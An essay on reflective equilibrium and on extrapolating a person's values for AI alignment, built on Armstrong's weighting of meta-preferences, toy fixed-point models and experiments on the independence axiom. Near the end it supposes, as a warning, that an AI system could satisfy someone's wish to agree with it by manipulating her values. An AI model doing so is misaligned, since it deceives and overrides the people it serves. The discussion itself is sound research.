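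Daniels also required a person's background theories to have some support of their own. Clara might defend giving away her savings by saying that people outside the community are corrupt. If her only evidence of their corruption is that they keep their savings, the theory adds nothing to the judgment she began with. She is then only in narrow equilibrium, though she seems to be in wide equilibrium because her views fit together across many subjects. Michael DePaul thought the requirement unnecessary, since anyone who invents background beliefs to protect her judgments isn't following the method. But Clara didn't invent hers; she learned them from people she trusted and may not realize that they are circular.

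### Finding the right values or making them right

Some philosophers use reflective equilibrium to look for moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks. On this view, a person can follow the method carefully and still be wrong, as a careful scientist can. T. M. Scanlon, who defends the method, says we can grant that someone has searched conscientiously for equilibrium without granting that she is justified in accepting the principles she reached.

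An idealizing subjectivist can make the bolder claim that being in equilibrium makes certain values right for Maya. On this view, there is no further fact about her values that she could miss. Rawls avoided the issue by describing the method as "a kind of psychology" that does not presuppose objective moral truths.

If Maya could end up in either of two equilibria, someone looking for moral truth can say that her method is good but imperfect and that at least one of the outcomes is mistaken. The subjectivist can't say this, because he has no standard by which either outcome could be mistaken. He has to say that both sets of values are right for her, that neither is, or that some further feature of one of them decides which is right.

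### Reflection as a map

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) set out a formal model of reflective equilibrium in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* and found that almost nobody had tried to do so before. A much simpler model can separate several questions that the single word "equilibrium" covers.

Let *V* be a person's values, and let *R*(*V*) be the values she would have after one round of reflection. *R* is then a map from values to values. An endpoint of reflection is a *V* for which *R*(*V*) = *V*. Mathematicians call this a fixed point. We can ask four things about it:

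- Does such a *V* exist?
- Is there only one?
- Would this person reach it from the values she has now?
- If she did, should she, or someone acting for her, follow it?

Suppose that *V* is a single number *x* between 0 and 1, and that small changes in *x* make only small changes in *R*(*x*). Then *R* must have a fixed point. Reflection can't lower *x* at 0 or raise it at 1, so somewhere in the range it must leave *x* unchanged. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to values described by any finite list of such numbers.

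If reflection can make sudden jumps, there may be no fixed point. For example, a man might resolve to give nothing to charity whenever he notices that he gives a lot, because he fears people are taking advantage of him. When he notices that he gives little, he is ashamed and resolves to give all he can. He will alternate forever. Even if a fixed point exists, reflection may not reach it. If *R*(*x*) = 1 − *x*, then 0.5 is a fixed point, but someone who starts at 0.6 goes to 0.4, back to 0.6, and so on.

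If each round shrinks the distance between any two people's views by at least some fixed proportion, there is exactly one fixed point and everyone approaches it. For example, if *R*(*x*) = 0.5*x* + 0.3, each round halves the distance and everyone approaches 0.6. Trammell's conditions made a person's scores for an act converge in a similar way. But if a person is only trying to make her views consistent, each round may not shrink distances like this.

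### Maya and Leo

Maya and her brother Leo often face choices between a large benefit to a stranger and a smaller one to their own family. Let *x* be the weight each gives to strangers, measured by the share of these cases in which they side with the stranger. Maya's *x* is 0.6 and Leo's is 0.4.

Both want to be more consistent. They go through their many cases one by one, and for each case they recall three of their earlier verdicts at random and adopt whichever verdict is in the majority. The chance that all three favored the stranger is *x*³, and the chance that exactly two did is 3*x*²(1 − *x*). Adding these gives

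*R*(*x*) = 3*x*² − 2*x*³.

For Maya, this is 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648. Leo's weight falls to 0.352. They then repeat the exercise with their new verdicts.

| Round | Maya | Leo |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.648 | 0.352 |
| 2 | 0.716 | 0.284 |
| 3 | 0.803 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.899 | 0.101 |
| 5 | 0.972 | 0.028 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

The fixed points are the solutions of *x* = 3*x*² − 2*x*³, which are 0, 0.5 and 1. Maya approaches 1 and Leo approaches 0. Hardly anyone would stay at 0.5, because each round makes any small deviation from it about 50% larger. Someone who starts at 0.51 eventually approaches 1, as Maya does, and someone who starts at 0.49 approaches 0, as Leo does.

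Maya and Leo each approve of the values they end up with. By then, the three verdicts Maya recalls all favor the stranger, while the three Leo recalls all favor the family. They used the same method and neither got a fact wrong, but the difference between them has grown from moderate to almost as large as possible.

A defender of wide equilibrium would say that they stopped too early, since neither considered the other's reasons. Scanlon sensibly recommends that people who reach different equilibria go back to where they diverged and ask whether one of them made a better decision there. Doing so might well reveal that Leo had never met any of the people he was turning away. But in the example as it stands, they would find only that one began at 0.6 and the other at 0.4. Scanlon thinks we could then judge both equilibria equally justified, and that this judgment would be as objective as ranking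 one above the other.

Small influences can matter for someone near the middle. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that the order and wording of moral problems affected even professional philosophers' judgments, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. If hearing the problems in a different order moved Maya from 0.51 to 0.49, she would end up in a different place.

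Catherine Elgin's version of the method would keep people closer to where they began. She thinks commitments that seem acceptable at the outset deserve some presumption in their favor, because otherwise people could make their views coherent by ignoring whatever doesn't fit. Suppose that after each round Maya and Leo each average their new weight with the one they started with. Maya then settles at about 0.68 and Leo at about 0.32. Each now has only one possible endpoint, and it still reflects the view they began with.

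DePaul worries that such a presumption would hold back someone who is right to change her mind completely, as a reader of Marx or Nietzsche might. Clara's case raises a different difficulty, because averaging with her values from before she joined the community would probably help her, but averaging with her current values would preserve what her leaders taught her.

### How easily values approve of themselves

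For any set of values, some map leaves it unchanged. Thorough enough indoctrination gives everyone the same values, whatever they believed before, and keeps them there. A man who dismisses every argument he hears has a map with *R*(*V*) = *V* for every *V*, so whatever he values is an equilibrium. A person's approval of her own values therefore counts for little unless we have some reason to trust the process that produced that approval.

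So when Clara learns exactly how the community trained her and is grateful for it, her gratitude may be no evidence that the life suits her. If the training makes nearly everyone grateful, including people whom the life suits badly, we should expect her to be grateful whether or not it suits her. Horror, on the other hand, would have counted heavily against the training. Her approval would be stronger evidence if she could easily have come to the opposite conclusion.

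People can reach opposing equilibria without any indoctrination. The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit compares a person to a corporation whose members want different things. An AI system could ask a person how to settle her inner conflicts, but Kulveit suspects that the choice of questions could determine the answer. Some questions might lead her to identify with explicit reasoning and want the part of her mind that builds arguments to have the final say. Others might lead her to identify with her heart and soul, and to give most weight to love, joy and feelings she can't put into words. Both self-images would be stable, because under each she would endorse the way she was settling her conflicts.

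Ben could be in this position. If an interviewer asks him to list the considerations for and against joining the orchestra, he might conclude that a sensible person decides by weighing them. If another interviewer asks what he remembers about his father teaching him to tune a viola, he might conclude that weighing is the wrong way to make such a decision. Maya and Leo ended up with different values because they started with different ones, but Ben starts from a single set of values. The interviewer's questions are part of *R*, so the two interviewers apply different maps to him.

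Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, agreed that there would almost certainly be several such outcomes. He wants to preserve all of a person's meta-preferences to some degree, so that the first one the questions bring out does not eliminate the rest.

### Settling by accident

In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong also objects that very simple or completely flat preferences reach equilibrium easily. Someone with flat preferences is indifferent between all outcomes, so those preferences can't conflict. Suppose Maya decides to drop every preference that she can't derive from a general principle. She gives up her special concern for her own town, then for human beings, and then for living things as opposed to stones. Her values no longer conflict, but only because she has hardly any left.

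He is also suspicious when very different people end up with the same values, since this suggests that the process has discarded most of what they started with. Under the map *R*(*x*) = 0.5*x* + 0.3, ten rounds reduce the difference between any two people to less than a thousandth of its original size. This convergence may be a good sign if there is a moral truth to find, since we should hope that people's differing errors disappear as they reflect. But if the aim is to find out what Maya in particular values, we learn almost nothing about her from a process that gives everyone 0.6.

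Values can also drift until they happen to reach a point where they stop changing. Suppose the weight Maya gives strangers goes up or down by 0.1 each year, with equal probability, for reasons as slight as a new neighbor or a bad book. If it reaches 0 or 1, she becomes a zealot and never changes again. Starting from 0.6, she has a 60 percent chance of stopping at 1 and a 40 percent chance of stopping at 0, and she takes 24 years on average to stop. Wherever she stops, she will be in equilibrium and will probably have reasons to offer for her view. But she will have stopped there because she could no longer change, not because anything she learned supported that view.

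Armstrong wants to prevent values from drifting in directions that nobody can control or foresee, so he has his own reason to look for stable values, but he would rather build them deliberately. He proposes combining a person's existing preferences into a single ranking of outcomes while losing as few of those preferences as possible. He accepts that the result will be messy, because he sees no reason to expect something simple from the human brain.

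### Absurd starting points

In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath describe someone whose considered judgments include the view that people are morally required to kill at random. He is calm, well informed, and confident, and he has nothing to gain. He adjusts his other judgments and principles to fit this view. Kelly and McGrath object that his view is as unreasonable afterward as it was before.

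In practice, wide reflection might well change his mind, since most people who held this view would also hold others that conflict with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that someone who has tested his views against many principles and theories has something in his favor that an unreflective person lacks. But neither point resolves the case of a man who would give up all his other views before his view about random killing.

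Carl Knight compares the killer to a scientist determined to believe in creationism. The scientist's conclusions may be absurd even though he seems to follow scientific procedure, and we don't usually blame the procedure. This is a reasonable defense of equilibrium as a way of finding moral truth, because no method of inquiry works for everybody. But it doesn't support the claim that equilibrium makes a person's values right for him, which implies that the killer has made no mistake.

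The obvious remedy is to let people begin only with judgments they are justified in holding, which would exclude the killer's. But then he would fail before he had done any reflecting, and something other than the equilibrium would determine which judgments are justified. Defenders of the method mostly reject this restriction because they think people should decide what counts as justified while reflecting, with all the relevant theories in view.

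Rawls's milder restrictions can backfire. Joseph Raz saw no reason to exclude hesitant judgments from the start, since people will probably drop the weak ones during reflection anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with far-right commitments who still feels a hesitant attraction to liberty and equality. A rule against hesitant judgments would remove that attraction and leave his firmest convictions in place. Clara might lose her few remaining doubts in the same way.

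Peter Singer would discount a different group of judgments. Many people think it is wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will kill others, but acceptable to divert the trolley so that it kills one person. Singer suggests that evolution gave people a strong emotional response to killing someone at close quarters, and that how close the killer is to the victim has no moral importance. A defender of wide equilibrium can reply that people should consider Singer's argument along with all the others. Singer calls a method that absorbs every criticism this way "close to vacuous".

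Scanlon thinks this charge is largely correct but not very damaging. Under the method, people still may not declare any class of judgments justified in advance or leave out any class of considered judgments. These rules give the method some content, but the same openness also admits the killer's judgment.

The conditions for considered judgment do exclude a few systems of values without appealing to an outside standard. If a community's principles require its members to be exhausted and afraid, then its members can't make considered judgments about those principles. This gives us a reason to distrust what Clara thought during her training, but not what she will think after a month of good sleep. The conditions also don't exclude the values of a cruel man who is well rested and unafraid.

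### Street's constructivism

One can also accept that absurd values may be right for someone. Constructivists explain moral truths or reasons by what people would accept after suitable deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* notes that some of them use reflective equilibrium to describe that deliberation. In Sharon Street's version, a consideration is a reason for a person if her judgment that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of all her other judgments about reasons.

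Street answers the worry that a theorist can make any values look good by choosing convenient rules for scrutinizing them. She derives the rules from what it means to judge that one has a reason. Suppose a woman says she has every reason to catch the 8:15 train, knows that she must leave now to catch it, and sees no reason to leave now. On Street's account, she doesn't really judge that she has reason to catch the train, rather than being mistaken about trains or value. Such rules apply to anyone who judges that she has reasons, so they don't depend on how a theorist would prefer her to turn out.

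This gives Clara grounds to reject her new convictions if the community left enough of her old outlook intact. She may still believe that nobody should deprive people of sleep to win their agreement. That belief counts against the convictions she acquired that way, even if she has never made the connection. If her teachers also replaced this belief and every other that could count against her new convictions, then those convictions pass, and Street's theory provides no outside standard by which they fail.

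Philosophers often test the theory on Allan Gibbard's imaginary Caligula, who wants above all to make others suffer and whose values are perfectly coherent. Street accepts that this Caligula has reason to torture people, though everyone else has excellent reasons to stop him. She adds that he would be very unlike any real emperor, who would have affections and fears that conflict with his cruelty. We may be thinking of the real emperor when we feel sure that Caligula is making a mistake. Korsgaard, by contrast, thinks her argument about valuing humanity rules out a fully coherent Caligula. In terms of the map, she holds that every fixed point includes some concern for other people, while Street thinks this depends on where a person starts.

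Street's position is consistent, and it is probably the one an idealizing subjectivist should take about Caligula. It is harder to apply to ordinary, inconsistent people. Suppose Leo judges that his family always comes first, and also that everyone's suffering matters equally. Whichever judgment he holds fixed, he will give up the other. A constructivist can say that the judgment he holds more firmly, or the one that more of his other judgments depend on, should win. That would give a plausible answer for Leo, but in Clara's case it would favor the convictions her community gave her, because those are her firmest and most central.

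## Conflict between levels: overriding or weighing

Leo's two conflicting judgments are on the same level. Nora's wish not to want revenge is one level above her desire for it, which may make the conflict between them easier to settle. An extrapolator could let the wish override the desire, however strong the desire is. Or the extrapolator could weigh the wish against the desire, counting revenge for less the more Nora cares about not being vengeful.

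### Rankings of rankings

Amartya Sen complained in *Rational Fools* (1977) that economists gave each person one ranking of outcomes and expected it to describe her interests, moral views and choices. John Harsanyi had already allowed people two rankings, one ethical and one personal. But as *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) explains, Sen saw that having two rankings gives a person no way to choose when they conflict.

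Sen's solution was to rank preference rankings themselves. A man who prefers lamb to lentils may wish he preferred lentils, in which case he ranks that preference above the one he has. Such a meta-ranking can also compare rankings that fall short of the ideal. The man may never live up to the ranking he considers most moral, but still judge the one he acts on better than a purely selfish one.

A meta-ranking can affect what people do. According to *Amartya Sen's commitments*, someone might order the lentils without preferring them, because he prefers a world in which he makes that choice. So a second-order preference can override a first-order one, though Sen didn't settle whether it always should.

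Richard Jeffrey's *Preferences among Preferences* (1974) fits these wishes into ordinary decision theory. In Jeffrey's theory people rank propositions, and "I prefer smoking to abstaining" is a proposition just as "I smoke" is. If *S* stands for smoking, a reluctant smoker has two preferences:

- *S* pref not-*S*
- (not-*S* pref *S*) pref (*S* pref not-*S*)

These don't contradict each other, because the first compares two ways of acting and the second compares two states of mind. Both can even belong to a single ranking. Suppose the smoker values the four possible combinations like this:

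| | Prefers smoking | Prefers abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Smokes | 6 | 0 |
| Abstains | 2 | 10 |

As long as he prefers smoking, he does better by smoking (6) than by abstaining (2). If a treatment could change his preference, he would take it, because he would then get 10. His second-order preference therefore gives him reason to take the treatment, but it doesn't outrank his preference for smoking or make it better for him to refuse today's cigarette.

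### The case for override

Under strict override, a lower preference matters only when the higher ones leave a question open. Philosophers call this lexical priority, after the way dictionaries order words, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same.

One argument for overriding is that a person has already taken the lower preference into account in forming the higher one. Nora formed her wish after noticing how much she wanted revenge and disliking it, whereas she didn't form her desire for revenge in response to the wish. Suppose a manager reads three reports and then makes a recommendation. Averaging her recommendation with the reports would count the reports twice. If Nora's wish is likewise her conclusion after considering everything she wants, then weighing it against her desire for revenge counts that desire twice.

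This is a good argument about higher-order preferences that are conclusions, but many aren't. Nora's wish is a flinch she feels when she catches herself imagining her revenge, and she may never have asked whether the colleague deserves it. A father who has been up all night with a sick child may briefly wish he loved her less, because life would be easier. Under strict override, an extrapolator would discard his love for his daughter because of that wish. A defender can restrict the policy to considered wishes, which would protect the father. But then the wish gets its authority from the consideration behind it, and a considered judgment about the child herself would have authority for the same reason.

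Another argument is that higher-order preferences express the person's own standpoint. An extrapolator is trying to find out what Nora values, and her anger may just be something that happens to her. This is Frankfurt's idea again, and *Desires... and Beliefs... of One's Own* calls his the most influential account of what makes a desire a person's own. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, questions whether the order of a desire explains which side of an addict's struggle people see as her true self.

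The practical argument for override is probably the best one. Override settles a conflict between levels without measuring anything, so it doesn't need the common scale that Nora's desires seem to lack. But it doesn't help with conflicts within a level, such as the one between her second-order wishes, and a defender who lets only fairly strong wishes override others still needs a way to measure strength.

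### Being about a desire

Watson's objection to Frankfurt applies directly to strict override, because a higher-order preference doesn't gain authority over a desire just by being about it. An appeal court's judgment and an angry letter to a newspaper can both be about the same verdict, but only the court can overturn it. The court has that power because of its place in the legal system, and the defender of override has to identify something in Nora that gives her higher-order preference comparable authority.

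The objection also applies to the preference for consistency, which theorists often treat as beyond question. Many procedures for extrapolating values require a consistent result and drop any preferences that prevent one. But wanting one's preferences to be consistent is a meta-preference, and some people hold it only weakly. If Nora's wish gets no special rank for being about other preferences, neither does the wish for consistency.

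The usual defense of a strict requirement is that inconsistency leads to losses. If the person with circular preferences about pizza toppings starts with mushrooms and pays ten cents for each swap she prefers, she will have mushrooms again after three swaps and be thirty cents poorer. That gives her a reason to stop swapping, but it hardly shows that she should give up a preference she cares about whenever it fits badly with the others, because the loss may be small and she can refuse the third swap.

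The wish for consistency also doesn't determine which preference to give up. If one pill would remove Nora's desire for revenge and another would remove her desire for peace, either would end that conflict, so something other than consistency has to make the first pill better than the second.

Some people care about consistency far more than this. Armstrong's *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* describes people who hold that the best outcome is always the one with the greatest total well-being. Some of them would much rather follow this principle 100 percent of the time than 99.99 percent of the time. A compromise that follows it in nearly every case still denies them what they most want, a principle without exceptions. A believer who wants God's will to come before everything else is in a similar position. An extrapolator who gives her faith nine tenths of the total weight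 has already decided against putting it first.

An extrapolator needs a result he can act on. If Nora's preferences favor both revenge and peace, he can't act on both. But this need comes from his job and doesn't make consistency one of Nora's deepest values. He can meet it with a tolerable compromise, without first making her more consistent.

### Armstrong's weighting

Armstrong has worked out the second policy in most detail. *Defining the ways human values are messy* (Armstrong, 2018) treats values, morals and preferences as the same kind of thing at the object level, since each ranks some states of the world or courses of action above others. People usually regard their morals as more fundamental than their tastes, and Armstrong lets their meta-preferences determine how much that distinction matters. A vegetarian's principle therefore counts for more than her liking for bacon only to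 the extent that she wants it to.

In his formal version, each preference has a weight, which measures how strongly the person holds it. It may also endorse other preferences or do the opposite, to some degree. A preference's adjusted weight is then

adjusted weight = own weight + the sum of (weight × endorsement) over the preferences that bear on it,

and if the result is below zero, it becomes zero. A meta-preference can therefore strengthen or weaken a lower preference, but how much depends on its own weight. Armstrong's examples elsewhere are a vague desire to live up to some formal standard of behavior and a strong love for a particular person. The vague desire need not defeat the love merely because it is on a higher level. The father's wish to love his daughter less would thus have very little effect.

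The limit at zero reflects the difference between withdrawing support from a desire and having the opposite desire. Someone who says "I'm not worried about my weight" withdraws support from the desire to be slim, but he isn't saying that he wants to be fat. Likewise, Nora's wish could at most reduce the weight of revenge to zero, but it couldn't give her a desire to see her colleague prosper.

Armstrong wants the procedure to be "adequate" rather than elegant. He means that it should avoid results that would be disastrous by the person's current values, and give a strong value or meta-value a strong influence unless the person's other values firmly oppose it. When a commenter on his post about messy values mentioned play, spontaneity and lack of inhibition, he answered that overly elegant systems lose such values. But he still requires the final ranking to be consistent, partly because he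 expects consistent rankings to be more stable. The procedure therefore weighs a person's own wish for consistency against many other considerations, but always enforces the designer's requirement. Nora didn't choose that requirement, though it is defensible if the ranking has to guide an AI system.

### Nora's case in numbers

A simplified version of Nora's grudge shows how much the outcome depends on the policy. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the strength of preferences this precisely.

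Her desire for revenge has strength 6 and her desire for peace has strength 5, so revenge outweighs peace if the extrapolator considers only these. Her wish not to want revenge has strength 2, and it cuts the weight of revenge by 20 percent, to 4.8, so peace now outweighs revenge. In Armstrong's formula, the wish has an endorsement of −0.6 toward revenge, since 6 − 2 × 0.6 = 4.8.

Nora also suspects she has this wish only because of how her parents raised her. Suppose this makes her want the wish to count for half as much. Its strength falls to 1 and the cut falls to 10 percent, so revenge has a weight of 5.4 and wins again.

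| Highest level consulted | Revenge, after weighing | Peace | Weighing favors | Strict override favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: the two desires | 6 | 5 | Revenge | No higher wish to apply |
| Second: her wish not to want revenge | 4.8 | 5 | Peace | Peace |
| Third: her distrust of that wish | 5.4 | 5 | Revenge | Peace |

Strict override still gives peace at the third level. Her distrust halves the wish from strength 2 to strength 1, but the wish outranks a first-order desire whatever its strength. If she had wanted to be rid of the wish altogether, override would have removed it, and revenge would have won, 6 to 5, with no higher preference left to apply.

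Suppose Nora also suspects that her distrust is only an excuse for taking revenge with a clear conscience, and wants the distrust to count for half. The distrust then removes a quarter of the wish instead of half, and revenge comes to 5.1. If every further level halved the effect of the one below it, the weight of revenge would go to 5.25, then 5.175, and converge to 5.2, much as Trammell's scores converged. The weights would favor revenge. But this convergence requires an endless series of identical suspicions, and Nora probably has only one or two.

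Weighing is also sensitive to small measurement errors. Revenge and peace tie when the cut is one sixth, or about 17 percent, so an extrapolator who estimated the effect of Nora's wish at 15 percent instead of 20 would reach the opposite result at the second level. Override isn't sensitive to such errors, but it is very sensitive to whether she has a given wish at all.

### Double counting, and what a pill could do

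Weighing can count the same concern twice. Nora may wish she didn't want revenge, but only because revenge would ruin the peace at work. Her desire for peace already has a weight of 5, and the wish would count it again by reducing the weight of her desire for revenge. One way to check is to imagine that the colleague is moving to another city, so that getting even would disturb nobody at the office. If the wish would disappear, it adds nothing to her desire for peace, and the extrapolator should leave it out. If she would still dislike being vengeful, she has a separate objection to revenge, which should count.

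Approval can also accumulate. Nora wants peace, is glad that she wants it, and on reflection is glad to be glad. If each of the two approvals raised the weight of peace by 10 percent, it would go from 5 to 5.5 to 6.05 and outweigh a desire for revenge that stayed at 6, even though she had learned nothing new about peace or revenge. Without some rule against this, weighing would favor whatever a person has spent the most time approving of. Presumably, a higher-order preference should add weight only when it rests on something the extrapolator hasn't counted yet.

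Another difficulty is that Nora's wish, taken literally, is about her state of mind. A pill that removed her desire for revenge would satisfy the wish completely, but leaving her colleague alone would not, since she might go on wanting revenge for years. On this reading, the wish gives her a reason of strength 2 to take the pill, but no direct reason to refrain from revenge if there is no pill. Jeffrey's smoker had the same kind of reason to seek treatment.

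Her wish may also mean that she doesn't want to act on her anger, which would make it what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. Then it does count against revenge. But it is so close to an ordinary preference about her own conduct that its being second-order hardly matters, and the extrapolator could weigh it, along with peace, against revenge.

Both override and Armstrong's weighting tend to assume that someone who would rather not have a desire also wants it to count for less. This is often true, as with an addict's craving. But a widower who wishes his grief would ease may still want to visit his wife's grave every Sunday, and a friend who discounted that desire because it came from unwelcome grief would misunderstand him. He might also refuse a pill for the grief if he thought it would make him care less about her. Asking people whether they would take a pill to remove a desire, and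 what they want done about the desire if there is no pill, would separate these cases better than asking whether they approve of it.

### Why weighing still needs an order

Weighing gives no level automatic authority, but an extrapolator who adjusts weights still has to decide which to adjust first. If he starts at the top, Nora's distrust halves her wish, the halved wish reduces the weight of revenge to 5.4, and revenge wins. If he starts at the bottom, the wish, still at full strength, reduces the weight of revenge to 4.8. Her distrust then weakens the wish too late to affect that weight, so peace wins.

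Armstrong's later proposal works from the top down, and each meta-preference may refer only to preferences below it, so the calculation can't go in circles. The top-down order also restores some influence to the higher levels, since a mistake at the top affects everything below. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* objects that people are unreliable at this kind of reasoning and often say things about it that would be disastrous if put into practice. The objection seems fair. Nora knows what it is like to be angry with a colleague, but she has little practice in deciding how much her suspicions about her upbringing should count.

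His earlier version avoids choosing an order by averaging over all of them. In any given order, a preference is affected only by those that come before it. With only the wish and the desire for revenge, there are two orders. Revenge has a weight of 4.8 if the wish comes first and 6 if the desire does, so the average is 5.4, and revenge wins even without Nora's distrust. Including the distrust gives six orders, in which revenge has a weight of 4.8 twice, 5.4 once and 6 three times, for an average of 5.5. Averaging weakens every meta-preference, because each one comes too late to affect its target in half of the orders.

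Preferences about their own weight cause trouble at any order. If someone wants simple preferences to count for more, and that preference is itself simple, it supports itself. If it has strength 1 and each round of adjustment adds half of its current strength, it becomes stronger than Nora's desire for revenge in the fifth round and keeps growing. The opposite preference, that simple preferences about one's values should count for nothing, undermines itself. If it counts, it requires that it be ignored, but ignoring it removes the reason for doing so.

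Armstrong prevents the direct form of this problem by setting every preference's endorsement of itself to zero, but two preferences can still form a loop. Suppose Nora's wish to be forgiving and her wish to stand up for herself both have strength 4, and each reduces the other by one and a half times its own current strength. If the extrapolator applies the wish to be forgiving first, it stays at 4 and the other falls to zero. If he applies the other wish first, the reverse happens. Both results are stable, and nothing in Nora's wishes favors one over the other. Armstrong averages the two results, which gives each wish a weight of 2 and treats the two orders as equally good.

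Nora may also have a view about whether to override or weigh. If she thinks higher wishes should always win, and no other wish of hers is higher, override makes that opinion decisive, while weighing gives it only as much influence as its strength allows. So the extrapolator needs a policy for handling her opinion before it can use it. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Armstrong lets people's values change parts of the method, but not how the weights are calculated. He doubts that many people have strong opinions about such things, and expects those who do to hold them mostly for the sake of a particular object-level value. Nora, for example, might well favor override when she is hoping for peace.

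Many people dislike being told what they really want and would reject an answer because someone else had worked it out. This attitude, which Armstrong calls "You're not the boss of me!", could defeat any method. Suppose Nora's preferences start at 5.4 for revenge and 5 for peace, and her resentment adds 1 to whichever option the extrapolator doesn't announce. Either answer he announces will be wrong once she hears it, because announcing revenge raises peace to 6, above revenge's 5.4, and announcing peace raises revenge to 6.4, above peace's 5.

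Armstrong isn't sure how serious this is. If Nora would object equally to every answer, her objection gives the extrapolator no reason to prefer one over another, so he may as well ignore it. If she would object less to some answers, or to some ways of reaching them, he can treat her resentment as a drawback and try to reduce it. Letting her help work out the answer might reduce it, because she may object less to peace than to having someone else choose it for her.

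The opposite wish, to agree with the values that an AI system works out for you, isn't safe either. If the system estimates that someone is equally likely to end up caring about something intensely or not at all, it may settle on a weight in the middle, which she will reject either way. Armstrong points out that the system could satisfy her wish for agreement by manipulating her until her values matched the ones it had worked out.

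## How people resolve conflicts between their principles and their choices

Few people have a considered policy about whether their principles should override their other preferences, but they still face conflicts between the two, and economists have studied how they respond. In a typical experiment, someone accepts a rule for her choices and then finds that she has broken it. She can change the choice, drop the rule, or leave the two in conflict. Most of these experiments use gambles because researchers can easily check whether a choice between gambles breaks a rule.

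### The independence axiom

Suppose Maya will draw one of a hundred numbered tickets. She chooses between gambles A and B, and then between C and D. The prizes are in millions of dollars.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people choose A, which guarantees them a million, over B. They then choose D over C because D offers nearly the same chance of winning and a much larger prize. But A and B pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C, and B is identical to D. Someone who cared only about the tickets on which her choice made a difference would therefore pick either A and C or B and D.

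The independence axiom turns this thought into a general rule. If a person prefers gamble *p* to gamble *q*, she should still prefer *p* when each comes mixed with the same third gamble *r*:

if *p* ≻ *q*, then λ*p* + (1 − λ)*r* ≻ λ*q* + (1 − λ)*r*.

The symbol ≻ stands for preference, and λ is the probability, above zero, of getting *p* or *q* instead of *r*. In Maya's case, *p* is a guaranteed million and *q* is a 10-in-11 chance of five million. A and C each contain an 11 percent chance of *p*, while B and D each contain an 11 percent chance of *q*. The other 89 percent is the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D. If Maya prefers *p* to *q*, the axiom requires her to choose A and C. If she prefers *q*, it requires her to choose B and D.

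The economist Maurice Allais devised problems like this to challenge expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, which relies on the axiom. At a conference in Paris in 1952, he posed one over lunch to Leonard Savage, who had just presented a version of the theory. Savage gave the answers that correspond to A and D. He later decided that he had made an error and switched from D to C, but he still felt drawn to his original answers (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020, *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*).

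Savage's preference for D over C was a first-order preference about money. The axiom restricts which preferences a person can have together, so wanting to satisfy it is a meta-preference. When Savage noticed the conflict, he kept the axiom and changed his choice. Allais thought a reasonable person could keep the choice and reject the axiom.

### Arguing with people about their choices

The first experiments tried to find out what ordinary people would do in Savage's position. MacCrimmon (1968), in *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*, gave 38 business people a series of choices presented as financial decisions. They then read two written answers, supposedly from other participants. One gave reasons for following the axiom, and the other gave reasons for choosing as Allais would, based on the appeal of certainty. After the participants said which answer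 they agreed with, MacCrimmon interviewed them. They moved toward the axiom during the interviews, but he did not report how many ended up with choices that matched the reasons they accepted. An interviewer who knows the theory can also persuade people while meaning only to explain it.

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky therefore dropped the interview in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). They asked 29 people to make hypothetical choices, gave each person a written argument against what they had chosen, and let everyone choose again. At the end, 17 of the 29 chose as Allais would. In a second experiment, another 39 people rated the arguments before making any choices. They tended to rate Allais's side higher, but then mostly chose as the axiom requires. Slovic and Tversky could not reconcile the two results.

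Researchers at the University of Osnabrück recently repeated the first of these experiments with 147 people and real payments. At the start, 60 people broke the axiom, and 32 of them changed their choices to comply after reading the case for it. But 33 of the 87 who had complied switched to breaking it after reading the case for Allais, so the number of violators went from 60 to 61. Many people were open to argument, and the direction in which they changed depended on which argument they read.

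People might also notice a problem without hearing an argument. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. They presented some choices in several ways that are equivalent under expected utility theory. When a student's answers differed, the researchers pointed this out and let the student reconsider. On average, the new answers fitted the axioms better, with one exception related to regret. However, the students never saw a general rule, so they could not respond by rejecting one.

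None of these experiments began by asking people which rules they wanted to follow, so we can't tell whether someone who kept an inconsistent pair of choices was rejecting a principle of her own or one of the experimenter's.

### Accepting the rule first

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) showed 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, six standard rules as simple diagrams. For each rule, participants could let it make a later choice for them or make that choice themselves. Because a rule they selected might determine their payment, they had a reason to select it only if they wanted their choices to follow it. About 85 percent of participants selected any given rule.

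The participants then chose among gambles with prizes of up to $30. Those who had selected a rule broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and their choices. They could change the rule, the choices, both or neither, and the instructions were neutral.

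The table shows what they did. It also includes results from a later online experiment with 500 people, which tested only the independence axiom, and results for "reversed" rules that Nielsen and Rehbeck designed to be unattractive.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choice | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules, laboratory | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
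| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| All six reversed, laboratory | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |
| Independence reversed, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |
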